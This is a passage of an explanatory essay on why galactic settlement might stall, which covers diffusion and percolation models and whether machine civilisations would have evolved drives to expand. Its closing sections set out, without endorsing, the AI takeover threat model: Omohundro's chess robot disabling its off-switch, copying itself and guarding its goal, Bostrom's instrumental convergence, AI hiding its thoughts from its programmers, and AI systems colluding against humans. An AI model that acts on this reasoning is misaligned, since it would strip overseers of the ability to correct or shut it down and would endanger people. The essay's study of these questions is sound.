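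Benford argued in his letter that evolution is unlikely to produce intelligent beings that live for thousands of years, so a probe programme that produces results after 1,000 to 10,000 years would have to outlast its planners many times over. Humans have never planned research on that timescale.

Drake called the arguments for and against aliens staying at home inconclusive. He said we are no better placed to theorise about alien societies than Aristotle was to theorise about physics, and he thought this uncertainty was a reason to search for them.

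### Settlement as diffusion

Newman and Sagan tried to show that settlement would be slow even if civilisations wanted it, using a model they first wrote up in 1978 and published in *Icarus* in 1981. They accused Hart of confusing the speed of the ships with the speed of the frontier. Hart had allowed each colony a pause about as long as a voyage, but they expected much longer pauses because each colony has to build up its resources before it can send out its own ships. They described the American exploration of the solar system as indirectly a Phoenician venture. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States sent spacecraft to the planets. Each colony took centuries or millennia to begin ventures of its own.

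Their model comes from ecology. Biologists had used a simpler version to describe how muskrats spread after their introduction to central Europe in 1905. In one dimension, the equation is

∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/p_s) + ∂/∂x [ D (p/p_s)^N ∂p/∂x ]

Here p is the population density at position x and time t. The first term on the right describes local growth. An uncrowded population grows at the rate γ, and growth stops when p reaches p_s, the most the environment can support. The second term describes migration from crowded places to emptier ones. D measures how readily people spread out when their worlds are full, and N measures how much emigration depends on crowding. If N is zero, crowding has no effect on how readily people leave, while if N is 1 or 2, hardly anyone leaves a world until it fills up.

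With growth, the solution settles into a front that advances at a constant speed,

v = k√(γD)

where k is 2 for N = 0, about 0.7 for N = 1 and about 0.45 for N = 2. They treated it as roughly 1. They calculated D as ΨΔx²/6, where Ψ is the share of a population that leaves for the next system each year, and Δx is the distance between habitable systems. Their preferred values were as follows.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
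|---|---|---|
| γ, growth rate | 0.0001 a year | About a sixth of the human rate in the centuries before 1750 |
| Ψ, emigration rate | 10⁻⁸ a year | A world of 10 billion launches one ship of 10,000 people each century |
| Δx, distance between habitable systems | About 10 light-years | A guess from models of how planets form |
| New civilisations in the galaxy | One every ten years | What they called a semi-informed guess |

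With these values, the front advances about 4 light-years in a million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. It would take around 24 billion years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. Newman and Sagan were more interested in how long the nearest civilisation would have to last for its front to reach us, which they calculated as 33 million years. By then it would have settled more than 200,000 planetary systems. (Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give the figure in the 1981 version as about 3 million years.) If the population doesn't grow at all, the time is 13 billion years, about the age of the universe.

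Population control slows the front because colonies have to fill up before they send out many settlers. A colony of 10,000 people that grows by 1 per cent a year reaches 10 billion in about 1,400 years. At Newman and Sagan's rate, it takes 138,000 years. With no growth, the same number of people spread out more and more thinly, and migrate less as they do. With N = 2, the radius of the settled region then increases as the eighth root of time, so it takes 256 times as long to reach twice the radius.

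They argued that population growth has to be slow because interstellar travel can't relieve overcrowding. They cited a calculation by von Hoerner in which the population grows at 2 per cent a year and settlers travel at the speed of light. After 500 years, every habitable planet within about 160 light-years is as crowded as the Earth, and growth has to slow down. They concluded that any society that lasts long enough to settle other stars must already have learned to limit its numbers.

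Eric Jones had simulated settlement driven by population growth and found that the settlement front moved at around a tenth of the speed of the ships, fast enough to fill the galaxy in about 10 million years. Newman and Sagan thought this was too fast because Jones let every full planet send colonists. They expected colonists to come only from the edge of the settled region, since the crowded worlds in the middle would need all their resources to sustain themselves and would have nowhere nearby to settle.

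But their estimate treats the stars as a smooth medium, which is reasonable only if the front is wide compared with the distance between stars. With their numbers it is far narrower. Suppose we instead calculate one star at a time, using the same growth rate and the same ship of 10,000 people. Each colony fills up in about 140,000 years and then settles a planet 10 light-years further on, so the front crosses the galaxy in about 1.4 billion years. That's still slow, but it's much less than 24 billion years and well within the galaxy's age.

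Newman and Sagan's model also assumes that settlers leave because their worlds are crowded, although the two hoped it would be "less vulnerable to charges of terrestrial chauvinism". According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, Wright and colleagues replied that crowding probably doesn't explain most human migrations, and would be a strange reason to cross interstellar space if the crossing doesn't relieve it. Settlers with another motive could leave before their planet filled up.

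Newman and Sagan accepted that a civilisation a billion or more years old could have reached us by now, but thought its motives would probably have "altered utterly". So for the oldest civilisations, which matter most to Hart's argument, they relied on a claim about motives after all.

### Whether survivors outgrow conquest

In 1983 Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler, whose approach they called solipsistic. They defended their growth rates and argued that self-copying probes would be too dangerous to build. They also argued that any long-lived civilisation will have learned to live peacefully with others. In their view, an aggressive species will eventually build weapons capable of destroying it, and if it doesn't learn to control its aggression soon afterwards, it will die out before it has settled much of the galaxy.

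A critic in Cato Unbound says that Sagan took a warning for humanity and applied it to every other species. On this view, Sagan wanted life and intelligence to be common, so he had to explain the silence by something that happens after intelligence evolves, and he chose self-destruction. Tipler's critics object to the same kind of projection when they say we can't assume that aliens share our urge to expand. By that reasoning, we can't assume that they share our experience with nuclear weapons either.

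Even if the argument is right about weapons, it mainly supports restraint towards neighbours who can retaliate. A species confined to one planet survives if its factions stop attacking each other, which they could do even if all of them wanted to settle Mars. Settling an empty star system threatens nobody. A species might also end its wars because one faction won, and the survivors would then be descended from conquerors. So survival seems to select for peace at home, but it is much weaker evidence of what a civilisation does with unoccupied stars.

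The danger also decreases once a civilisation spreads out, because a war on one planet no longer kills everyone. Suppose a species runs a 10 per cent risk of destroying itself each century and needs five centuries to found colonies that can survive without it. Even if it stays just as aggressive, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving that long. The argument works only if the risk is much higher or the wait much longer. Tipler's probes would shorten the wait, because the species only has to survive until it launches one.

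In their earlier paper, Newman and Sagan also argued that immortality might lead to restraint. An advanced society might cure disease and ageing, so that people die only in accidents. Spaceflight would be more dangerous than staying at home. If a taste for risk is inherited, those without a passion for long life would gradually die off, leaving a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis". Newman and Sagan also wondered whether our wish to settle the stars is partly a quest for immortality, which immortal people wouldn't need.

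This explains why the home planet might become cautious, but not what happens to the people who leave. Some of them die, but the rest have colonies to themselves, so those colonies start with a population of risk-takers. A home planet that keeps losing its adventurers would become very cautious, while the frontier would become less cautious.

### Fronts that run out of stars

Expansion might also stall because ships can only reach a few stars. The physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 to model it with percolation theory. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) explains that researchers developed the theory to study how liquids move through porous materials. In Landis's model, ships have a maximum range, and some colonies permanently stop sending them. On a simple cubic grid, where every star has six neighbours within range, expansion dies out if fewer than about 31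 per cent of colonies carry on. Slightly above that threshold, it can continue indefinitely but leaves gaps, and the Earth might be in one of them. These gaps form where colonies that have stopped expanding surround a group of empty stars, because nobody else is close enough to reach them.

Landis's model doesn't require the founding civilisation to change its mind, but it does require many of its colonies to lose interest in expanding. The selection argument also allowed for this, but it assumed that a single expansionist colony could keep founding others for as long as there was room. Landis's colonies soon run out of neighbours, so his model depends on ships having a short range.

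Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman tested the idea with simulations that ran for 250,000 years. The largest gap they found inside the settled region was about 30 light-years across, according to a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams. Anyone in the middle of such a gap would be about 15 light-years from the nearest colonies, and our radio broadcasts travelled that far long ago. Hair and Hedman concluded that we are very unlikely to be undiscovered in a gap. This gives us good reason to think that neighbours would know about us, but less reason to think that they would have come here.

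Most of these models also keep the stars in fixed positions, although real stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included this motion and tried to avoid assumptions about what civilisations want. They simulated boxes of 10,000 systems moving at random. Every settled system launched a ship to the nearest available target as soon as it had a ship ready and a target in range. They also allowed for only some systems being worth settling. They called this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet looks habitable but settlers can't live there.

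When the stars stand still, settlers get stuck if a cube with sides as long as their ships' range contains fewer than about 0.88 suitable systems on average. Near the Sun, a cube 10 light-years across contains about 2.3 stars, so settlers whose ships have that range get stuck if fewer than about 38 per cent of systems are suitable. But when the stars move, new targets eventually drift into range, and settled stars carry their inhabitants into new regions. Even with very slow or short-range ships, the settlement front crosses the galaxy in at most about 300 million years. This is strong evidence against the idea that limited ship range permanently stalls expansion.

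The settlements might not last, however. Let T_s be the average lifetime of a settlement and T_l the average time it takes to launch a ship at a suitable target. Once the population stops changing, the settled share of suitable systems is

X = 1 − T_l/T_s

If settlements last a million years and launch once every 900,000 years, 10 per cent of suitable systems have settlers at any time. If they launch every 100,000 years, 90 per cent do. If settlements usually die before launching anything, the model predicts that the share falls to zero and the civilisation disappears, although in the simulations settlements in some close groups of stars survived by repeatedly resettling each other's systems. The model counts a settlement as dead if it loses the ability to launch ships or permanently loses interest in doing so, and this definition brings motives back into the model.

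Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues argued that this breaks the link between Fact A and Hart's conclusion. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have left nothing for us to find. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* says we should ask whether anyone has settled the solar system recently. In one example, where 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that nobody has settled here in the past million years, even though the galaxy is inhabited. In another simulation, with a few surviving clusters, the chance was about 89 per cent.

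The one in ten figure depends heavily on the choice of a million years, which they based partly on the length of their simulations. In their simple formula, the chance of being left alone falls exponentially with time, so one in ten over a million years becomes one in ten billion over 10 million years. They expected longer simulations with clusters to give less extreme results, and called for further work on how long evidence of a settlement would last. The explanation also works best when each settlement founds about one successful successor before it dies. If it usually founds several, the galaxy fills up again.

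A later simulation by Wright and colleagues shows how much the lifetime of settlements matters. Centauri Dreams reports that each simulated settlement could launch only one ship every 100,000 years, with a range of about 10 light-years, yet settlers still spread rapidly through the galaxy. Each settlement lasted 100 million years. By the formula above, settlers would occupy 99.9 per cent of suitable systems if each launch found a target.

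More systems might also be suitable for machines, since habitability matters less to them than to settlers, as the astronomer David Kipping has remarked. Tipler's probes need only asteroids or comets, and if nearly every star has some, the probes would have enough targets within 10 light-years even without waiting for stars to move. The Aurora effect is therefore a better reply to Hart than to Tipler.

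Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also made a narrower accusation of projection. They thought Hart's argument assumed that Earth's life-supporting resources made it an attractive target, and that this might reflect a human habit of confusing exploration with conquest. A very old civilisation might leave inhabited systems alone, as in the zoo hypothesis, and could still expand everywhere else.

### Enough energy at home

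A civilisation might stop growing because it has enough. Haqq-Misra and Baum's "sustainability solution" starts from the observation that rapid growth can't continue for long. As Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues summarise this kind of argument, a civilisation needs low population growth to last, and one with low growth won't settle nearby systems.

Sustainability rules out the rapid growth of the past two centuries, but expansion between the stars doesn't need growth anywhere near that fast. Newman and Sagan's model uses a rate of 0.01 per cent a year, which nobody would notice in a lifetime. If there were always room for the extra people, that rate would still multiply a population by 100 billion in about 250,000 years. A planet with a stable population could also send away a few thousand people every century and replace them with slightly more births.

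In 2024, Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and colleagues used energy needs to argue for saturation. They imagined a population of 30 billion, nearly four times the present one, all with a high standard of living. According to Centauri Dreams, they found that such a civilisation would use much less energy than its planet receives from sunlight. They argued that people had expected advanced civilisations to capture all the light of their star mainly because of an assumption that energy use would keep growing at a fixed rate. Kopparapu concluded that civilisations may not feel compelled to expand across the galaxy. The United Nations forecast for our own population also supports saturation, since it expects a peak of a little over 10 billion this century and then a decline.

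One reader of the article objected that demand doesn't level off when everyone is comfortable, because people go on envying the very rich and mining poorer ores takes more energy. Another pointed to AI as a new source of demand. A third thought some dissidents would always want to leave, so expansion would become very slow but never stop.

The dissidents seem to be the most serious problem for Kopparapu's conclusion. His calculation shows that a comfortable civilisation doesn't need other stars for energy, but most arguments for expansion don't depend on an energy shortage. People might leave out of curiosity, to escape a government or to make sure someone survives a disaster. Kopparapu allows that civilisations may expand to nearby star systems. But each colony has its own nearby systems, and if some colonies settle those in turn, their descendants could eventually cross the galaxy without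 anyone planning it.

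## The case that machine successors would lack Darwinian drives

The dissidents who might leave a comfortable planet are living beings whose restlessness may come from evolution. Some astronomers and historians think that such beings are only a brief stage in a civilisation's history, and that machines soon take over and need not inherit their motives. If so, the galaxy could contain many postbiological civilisations (ones whose dominant members are machines, or otherwise no longer products of biological evolution) that are able to expand but do not want to.

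### A short biological stage

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio made this case in a 2024 *Scientific American* article, "Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It". They think chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, that ours may already be near the limit, and that computers have no such limit. Machines might overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years, perhaps in deep space, since they would need neither water nor air. If a civilisation spent 10,000 years in organic form and its machine successors lasted a billion years, someone who came across it at a random moment would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding the organic stage.

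Rees and Livio do not think that civilisations lasting this long make the Fermi paradox worse, even though they would have more time to reach us. They write that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection, and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The machines might lead quiet, contemplative lives. Rees makes the same argument in a piece for the SETI League, a group that supports amateur searches for alien signals, where he says that Darwinian selection has favoured both intelligence and aggression.

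"Need not" means only that a machine civilisation could stay at home, but this explanation of the silence requires that such civilisations did. Rees and Livio also conclude that we won't be able to understand these machines' motives, which makes it hard to predict that the machines would live quietly. Rees and Livio seem to accept this uncertainty, since they recommend looking for huge structures around other stars and for alien artefacts in our own solar system.

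The historian of science Steven Dick had already estimated the timescales in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He calls a universe postbiological if most of its intelligence has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Assuming that intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve after a suitable star forms, it could have appeared in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. Cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, so culture can transform a civilisation within thousands of years. Dick thought this would probably include building machines with greater mental capacity than their makers. Tipler had assumed that his machines would stay under their makers' control. Dick argued that if they took over instead, the psychology of biological beings would no longer decide what happened.

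In place of Darwinian drives, Dick suggested an "Intelligence Principle". It holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence, and that any intelligence that can be improved will be. This leaves open whether machines would expand, because a civilisation that wants more intelligence could redesign its existing computers or take over another star and build more.

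### Empires and city-states

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) argues that an advanced postbiological civilisation would resemble a "city-state" more than an "empire-state", though Ćirković admits that both models are oversimplified extremes. An empire-state treats limits to growth as obstacles to overcome. It spreads among the stars, uses the resources of a large volume of space, and keeps adding to its population. A city-state accepts the limits and tries to use what it has efficiently, above all for computation. It stays in its own planetary system, perhaps fetching some material from neighbouring ones. It also limits its size, because beyond a certain point, delays and noise in communication between distant parts make it less efficient.

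Ćirković's main argument is about motive. Living things fill every available niche because natural selection favoured those that did. He thinks this is a consequence of one mechanism of evolution, not a property of life or intelligence as such. He asks us to imagine uploaded minds running as software in the virtual cities of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. They have no genes to pass on, no competitors for food, no relatives to favour and no minimum population to maintain. He calls many futurists inconsistent because they explain human colonisation by evolved drives, expect our descendants to become machines, and still expect those machines to go on colonising.

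The argument that machines would lack Darwinian drives is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on inheritance alone to explain expansion, as Tipler did in part of his 1980 paper. But a machine without those drives might still expand to gain resources for its other goals, or because its makers told it to explore. Ćirković also notes that uploaded minds could copy themselves and send the copies on intergalactic trips using few resources. If travel takes so little, even a weak motive might be enough for them to expand.

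He has a better answer to the claim that survival will force civilisations to leave. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 per cent of its mass into usable energy. The gravitational field of the star's remnant (a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole) holds at least ten times as much. An efficient civilisation could therefore stay long after its star stopped shining, and would travel only if it chose to. This weakens Tipler's later argument from the death of the home star.

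Ćirković's other reasons against colonising are more mixed. He thinks Spain and Portugal lost more from their empires than they gained, and that the costs would be far higher in space if a civilisation had to fight for its colonies. Military and colonising forces might also turn against the citizens who paid for them. Settlers would ruin any native life. NASA took the risk of contamination seriously enough to redirect its Galileo spacecraft at the end of its mission, to protect Jupiter's moon Europa. War and harm to native life are reasons to avoid inhabited worlds, but don't apply to a lifeless system.

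He also points out that history contains countless city-states but no more than two dozen empires, though he calls the argument from history his weakest. It seems weak because a few empires ruled a large share of the world's land and people. The Hart-Tipler conjecture is about who ends up occupying territory, so a rare empire could still fill the galaxy even if most civilisations were city-states.

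Ćirković thinks his city-states would watch the rest of the galaxy carefully, with large telescopes and a network of tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. This helps against Hart's argument but is awkward against Tipler's, because if city-states monitor the whole galaxy, some of their probes should be here. Ćirković could reply that we wouldn't notice machines that small. He may be right, but then his model explains why no one has settled here and doesn't predict that probes are absent.

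### Computing in the cold

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, tried to work out where a civilisation devoted to computation would live. They started from a limit on how much information a computer can process with a given amount of energy,

I_max = ΔE / (k_B T ln 2)

Here I_max is the number of bits, ΔE is the energy used, T is the temperature of the computer, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A computer at half the temperature can process twice as many bits with the same energy. Refrigeration doesn't help, because it uses energy too, so the computer needs cold surroundings. The coldest natural surroundings are about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

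Starlight keeps everything inside the galaxy warmer than this, but it gets fainter towards the edge. Far enough out that nearly all the stars lie closer to the centre, the temperature of a large solid object falls in inverse proportion to the square root of its distance from the centre. Moving four times as far out would halve the temperature and double the computation. The outskirts also have fewer exploding stars. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore proposed that advanced civilisations tend to migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce. They thought the benefits would soon outweigh the energy used in moving, since a compact civilisation could travel slowly, as stored information, and use very little.

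They acknowledged that their most controversial assumption was that all advanced civilisations would try to make their information processing as efficient as possible. Even if that is true, the amount of computation depends on energy as well as temperature. Far from the centre, a civilisation that quadrupled its distance would double the computation it got from each unit of energy. If it acquired a thousand stars like its own, it would have about a thousand times as much energy. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would do both, and most of the gain would come from expansion.

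Ćirković and Bradbury argue that a civilisation would avoid scattering because of the delay in communication. A message between stars five light-years apart takes five years each way, so computers around the two stars could not work together as a single fast mind. They suggest that, beyond some level of complexity, it is very hard to separate an intelligent part from the rest. The delay is a reason not to scatter only if the civilisation wants to be one mind rather than many.

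The futurist John Smart takes the preference for compactness further. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, proposes in his "transcension hypothesis" that advanced intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated" to venture into inner space. Messerly (2016), in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, explains that inner space means ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computation, ending in something like a black hole. Smart expects the older civilisations that have done this to lie in an inner ring of the galaxy, while Ćirković and Bradbury expect theirs near the rim. Both predictions start from efficient computing, which suggests that efficiency alone doesn't tell us much about where a civilisation would go. Smart's hypothesis would completely explain the silence if every civilisation were fated to turn inwards, but the only one we can study,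 our own, hasn't done so.

### Whether selection acts on machines

Rees and Livio simply assume that natural selection will stop when machines take over. But biologists don't define selection by what it acts on. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writes that selection works "in silico just as well as in carbon". Dick mentions in his own paper that social scientists have built Darwinian models of culture, so a change from biological to cultural evolution doesn't necessarily end selection.

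The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three. He was writing about AI on Earth, where companies and armies compete to use the most effective systems, but we can apply the same conditions to a machine civilisation in space.

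Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because different users want different things and because groups of specialists do better than groups of identical members. A civilisation consisting of one integrated mind would lack this variation. A population of self-copying probes would probably have it, since they would find different raw materials and energy sources around different stars and have to adapt. But for selection to act on their motives, the probes must vary in motives that affect how many copies they make. If all probes launch copies as soon as they can and differ only in how they mine asteroids, selection might produce better miners without changing their motives.

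Inheritance seems easier for machines than for animals because a machine can copy its program almost exactly. Hendrycks argues that inheritance doesn't require such close copying. A new AI system only has to resemble the previous one to some degree, which could happen because its designers reused an old design or because it imitated an older system. He adds that change can be fast as long as each version resembles the one just before it. Inheritance would fail if machines rethought their goals so thoroughly in every generation that those inclined to colonise were no more likely than others to produce successors with the same inclination.

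The third condition is the one a quiet civilisation might not meet. If its machines repair themselves and never make copies, none can outbreed the others. Some may still last longer, so selection would favour durability, but a durable machine has no particular reason to travel. Once machines copy themselves, they would all have to do so at the same rate to prevent selection, which seems unlikely if some reach richer systems or launch sooner.

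Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its number of successors, and a bar marks the population average. None of these definitions involves genes. The covariance in the first term measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term averages the change in the trait between individuals and their successors, weighting each individual by its number of successors.

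Suppose that half the machines in a population are expansionist, with z equal to 1 for them and 0 for the rest. In each generation, every expansionist machine is replaced by three successors and every other machine by one. The first term of the Price equation is then 0.25, and the expansionist share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose that a third of the expansionists' successors lose the motive. The second term becomes −0.25, and the share stays at 50 per cent. So selection can favour expansionists without increasing their share, provided that enough of their successors lose the motive in each generation.

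Ćirković and Bradbury expect postbiological evolution to be deliberate and "quasi-Lamarckian", with individuals passing on improvements made during their own lives. This changes where new variants come from, but variants that make more copies of themselves would still become more common. Ćirković's other example of an alternative to selection is genetic drift, in which traits spread by chance. Drift matters most in small populations, so it might well dominate in a compact city-state. But the city-state would then escape selection partly because it had stayed small, so we can't simply assume a lack of selection to explain why it doesn't grow.

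In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich question how much the three conditions tell us. They address Hendrycks's claim that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. They accept that AI could meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. They compare AI development with domestication. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and can select for docility, and AI developers can do something similar, even in a competitive market.

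This is a good reply only while somebody chooses which machines reproduce. A dog breeder has to see the dogs and be able to stop some of them from breeding. A machine ten light-years away will have built and launched its copies long before anyone at home can object, so its makers have to rely on what they built into it before launch. The comparison with domestication therefore works much better for AI on Earth, or for a civilisation within one planetary system, than for probes spreading between the stars.

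### Suppressing selection

A machine civilisation might prevent selection by copying its programs almost perfectly. Suppose it has one machine at each of 10¹¹ stars, and each machine rewrites its stored program once a century to repair damage. Over 10 million years, that makes 10¹⁶ copies. To expect less than one uncaught error in total, the civilisation would need the chance of an uncaught error in each copy to be below 10⁻¹⁶.

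Random copying errors are easy to detect. A machine can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the program, and recalculate it after each copy to check for changes. A good 64-bit checksum misses about one random error in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Even if every one of the 10¹⁶ copies were damaged, the chance that any error went undetected would be below one in a thousand, and a longer checksum would reduce it further.

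Other kinds of change are harder to prevent. The checking hardware can break, and a machine with a broken checker might build others with the same fault. Machines that learn are also designed to change. A probe that adapts to a new star system has to rewrite some of what it knows, and a checksum can't detect whether it now interprets its instructions differently. The civilisation would need a way to keep goals fixed while everything else changed, and that method would have to keep working through every redesign for millions of years.

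Even if error correction made copying perfect, it would not necessarily produce restraint. Perfect copying preserves whatever goals the first machines had, so a probe instructed to spread would keep spreading. Without selection, a machine civilisation's behaviour would depend much more on its original goals, which came from makers shaped by natural selection. If those makers wanted to explore, error correction would support Tipler's argument by keeping the probes to their task.

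The other way to prevent selection is for one authority to control all copying. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented coordination could "thwart natural selection" by ending competition. He suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would jointly stop any member from seizing power. He warns that the group would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against humans.

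Such an authority would face the delay in sending orders between the stars that Tipler mentioned. Suppose a colony 10,000 light-years from the centre of authority started copying itself without permission, and the number of colonies doubled every 10,000 years. The news would take 10,000 years to arrive, and ships sent at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 100,000. By then there would have been eleven doublings, and the ships would find more than 2,000 colonies. The authority could instead fill the galaxy with police probes, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggested, but it would have to keep them all loyal. Ćirković and Bradbury, discussing protection against supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, doubted that policing the galaxy would ever be worth the cost.

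A city-state has a much easier job, because light crosses the orbit of Neptune in about eight hours. Its government could watch every shipyard, but would have to do so for as long as the civilisation lasted. To have a 90 per cent chance of preventing every unauthorised launch over 10 million years, it would have to keep the average rate to no more than one escape every 95 million years. Anyone who escaped could then make copies without supervision.

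If the city-state were a single mind, nobody inside it would want to escape. This is probably the most convincing version of Ćirković's case, but the mind would have to be careful about what it sent out. A probe clever enough to run a mining operation and build copies of itself around another star might be a second mind, and messages between the two would take years. Ćirković and Bradbury thought such delays might be a problem for all but the simplest interstellar drones.

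## The argument that an expansionist AI would wipe out humanity

Some researchers also use the claim that machines would lack Darwinian drives to argue that AI on Earth won't turn on us. People who think that an expansionist AI would wipe out humanity give two different reasons, and often fail to distinguish them. In one, the AI is hostile because it has the motives of an evolved animal, such as a desire to dominate others or a fear of death. In the other, it has no such motives and no ill will towards us, but humans are in the way of its task, which it can do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

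Both AIs would be ready to destroy us. Rees, Livio and Ćirković doubted that a machine without evolved drives would have a reason to expand, and only the second argument gives one.

### Motives like ours

An AI might acquire animal motives through selection, which could favour the systems that spread most, as Hendrycks argues, or it could pick them up from us. Language models learn to predict human writing, much of which is about ambition, rivalry and fear of death. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said in January that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive.

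The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already replied to such fears in 2019, in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator". They think we confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Intelligence seems unlikely to explain this difference, since both sexes belong to the same intelligent species. LeCun and Zador conclude that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and that it can serve whatever goals we set.

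The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who fear an AI takeover project the psychology of domineering males onto intelligence. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry 2026) contrasts real systems with the computer in the film *2001*, which begs an astronaut not to shut it down. Boudry and Friederich point out that this reasoning suggests we have more to fear from evolved aliens than from machines we build.

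This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a clever machine must want power. It's a less complete answer to Hendrycks's argument about selection, or to the worry that a model trained on the writing of evolved beings might acquire some of their motives by imitation. However, a chatbot that writes like someone who fears death might not act on that fear in other tasks.

### A machine with a task

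The computer scientist Omohundro set out the second argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to stop its owner from switching it off, because it would then play no more games.

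Suppose the robot plays 20 games a day and would otherwise run for ten years, a total of 73,000 games. If its owner plans to switch it off after one year, it loses 65,700 of them. If it values only games, it would give up a day's play to disable the switch. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines, since more robots can play more games. It would not need to fear death or wish to rule anyone to do these things. Omohundro added that the robot would protect its goal from alteration, because a future version that preferred draughts would stop playing chess.

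*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) split the argument into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These instrumental goals include staying in operation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, and acquiring technology and resources. Bostrom disliked calling them "drives", since most people file their tax returns to save trouble later, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

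Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that an AI need not value its own survival. He thinks an AI could be much less like us than an alien would be. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, while an AI might care only about calculating the digits of pi. But he thinks such an AI would still have a reason to spread through space. Once it can build a von Neumann probe, it can acquire the resources of a large part of the universe with one successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to work out how best to run the planet. He expects the result to be a sphere of machinery growing at some fraction of the speed of light, which is the expansion Tipler predicted, but without his appeal to biology.

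Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI of this kind would probably kill us. They think developers will fail to give it the intended goals. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared training an AI to evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sweet food helped them survive and reproduce, and anyone watching would have thought it was working well. The same taste now leads people to eat food that makes them ill. He thinks training could likewise give an AI goals that look right until its circumstances change.

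The whole argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A very intelligent AI could have almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and for an AI that stays in operation.
3. A capable enough AI will recognise this and act on it, unless its developers prevent it.
4. The developers fail to make it care about human welfare.
5. It becomes powerful enough to overcome human resistance.
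6. Humans occupy resources that it could use, and might switch it off or build a rival, so it does better by removing them than by leaving them alone.

The objection about projected dominance doesn't contradict the first two premises. LeCun and Zador come close to stating the first when they say that intelligence doesn't supply a goal. They disagree with the argument about whether people will stay in control, because they expect AI to pursue the goals we set and remain under our command. But the chess robot also pursues the goal its makers set, and it causes trouble because they told it nothing else.

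According to a review of the book in Lawfare, the case depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The first two questions correspond to premises 4 and 5. The third matters because weaker systems might fail in ways that teach people how to build safer ones. Such failures would help less if AI improved very quickly, which is likely according to a list of premises on Econlib (2016). The same list includes the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would seek resources and hide its real thoughts from its programmers. The critic who responded to the list point by point answered "Agree" to this claim.

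### Whether it would ever have enough

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals we give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that humans don't operate this way. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't start by accumulating all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

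Bostrom had anticipated this objection with an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would help less than the one before, but it would still help. He said the AI could continue without limit if doing so had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do.

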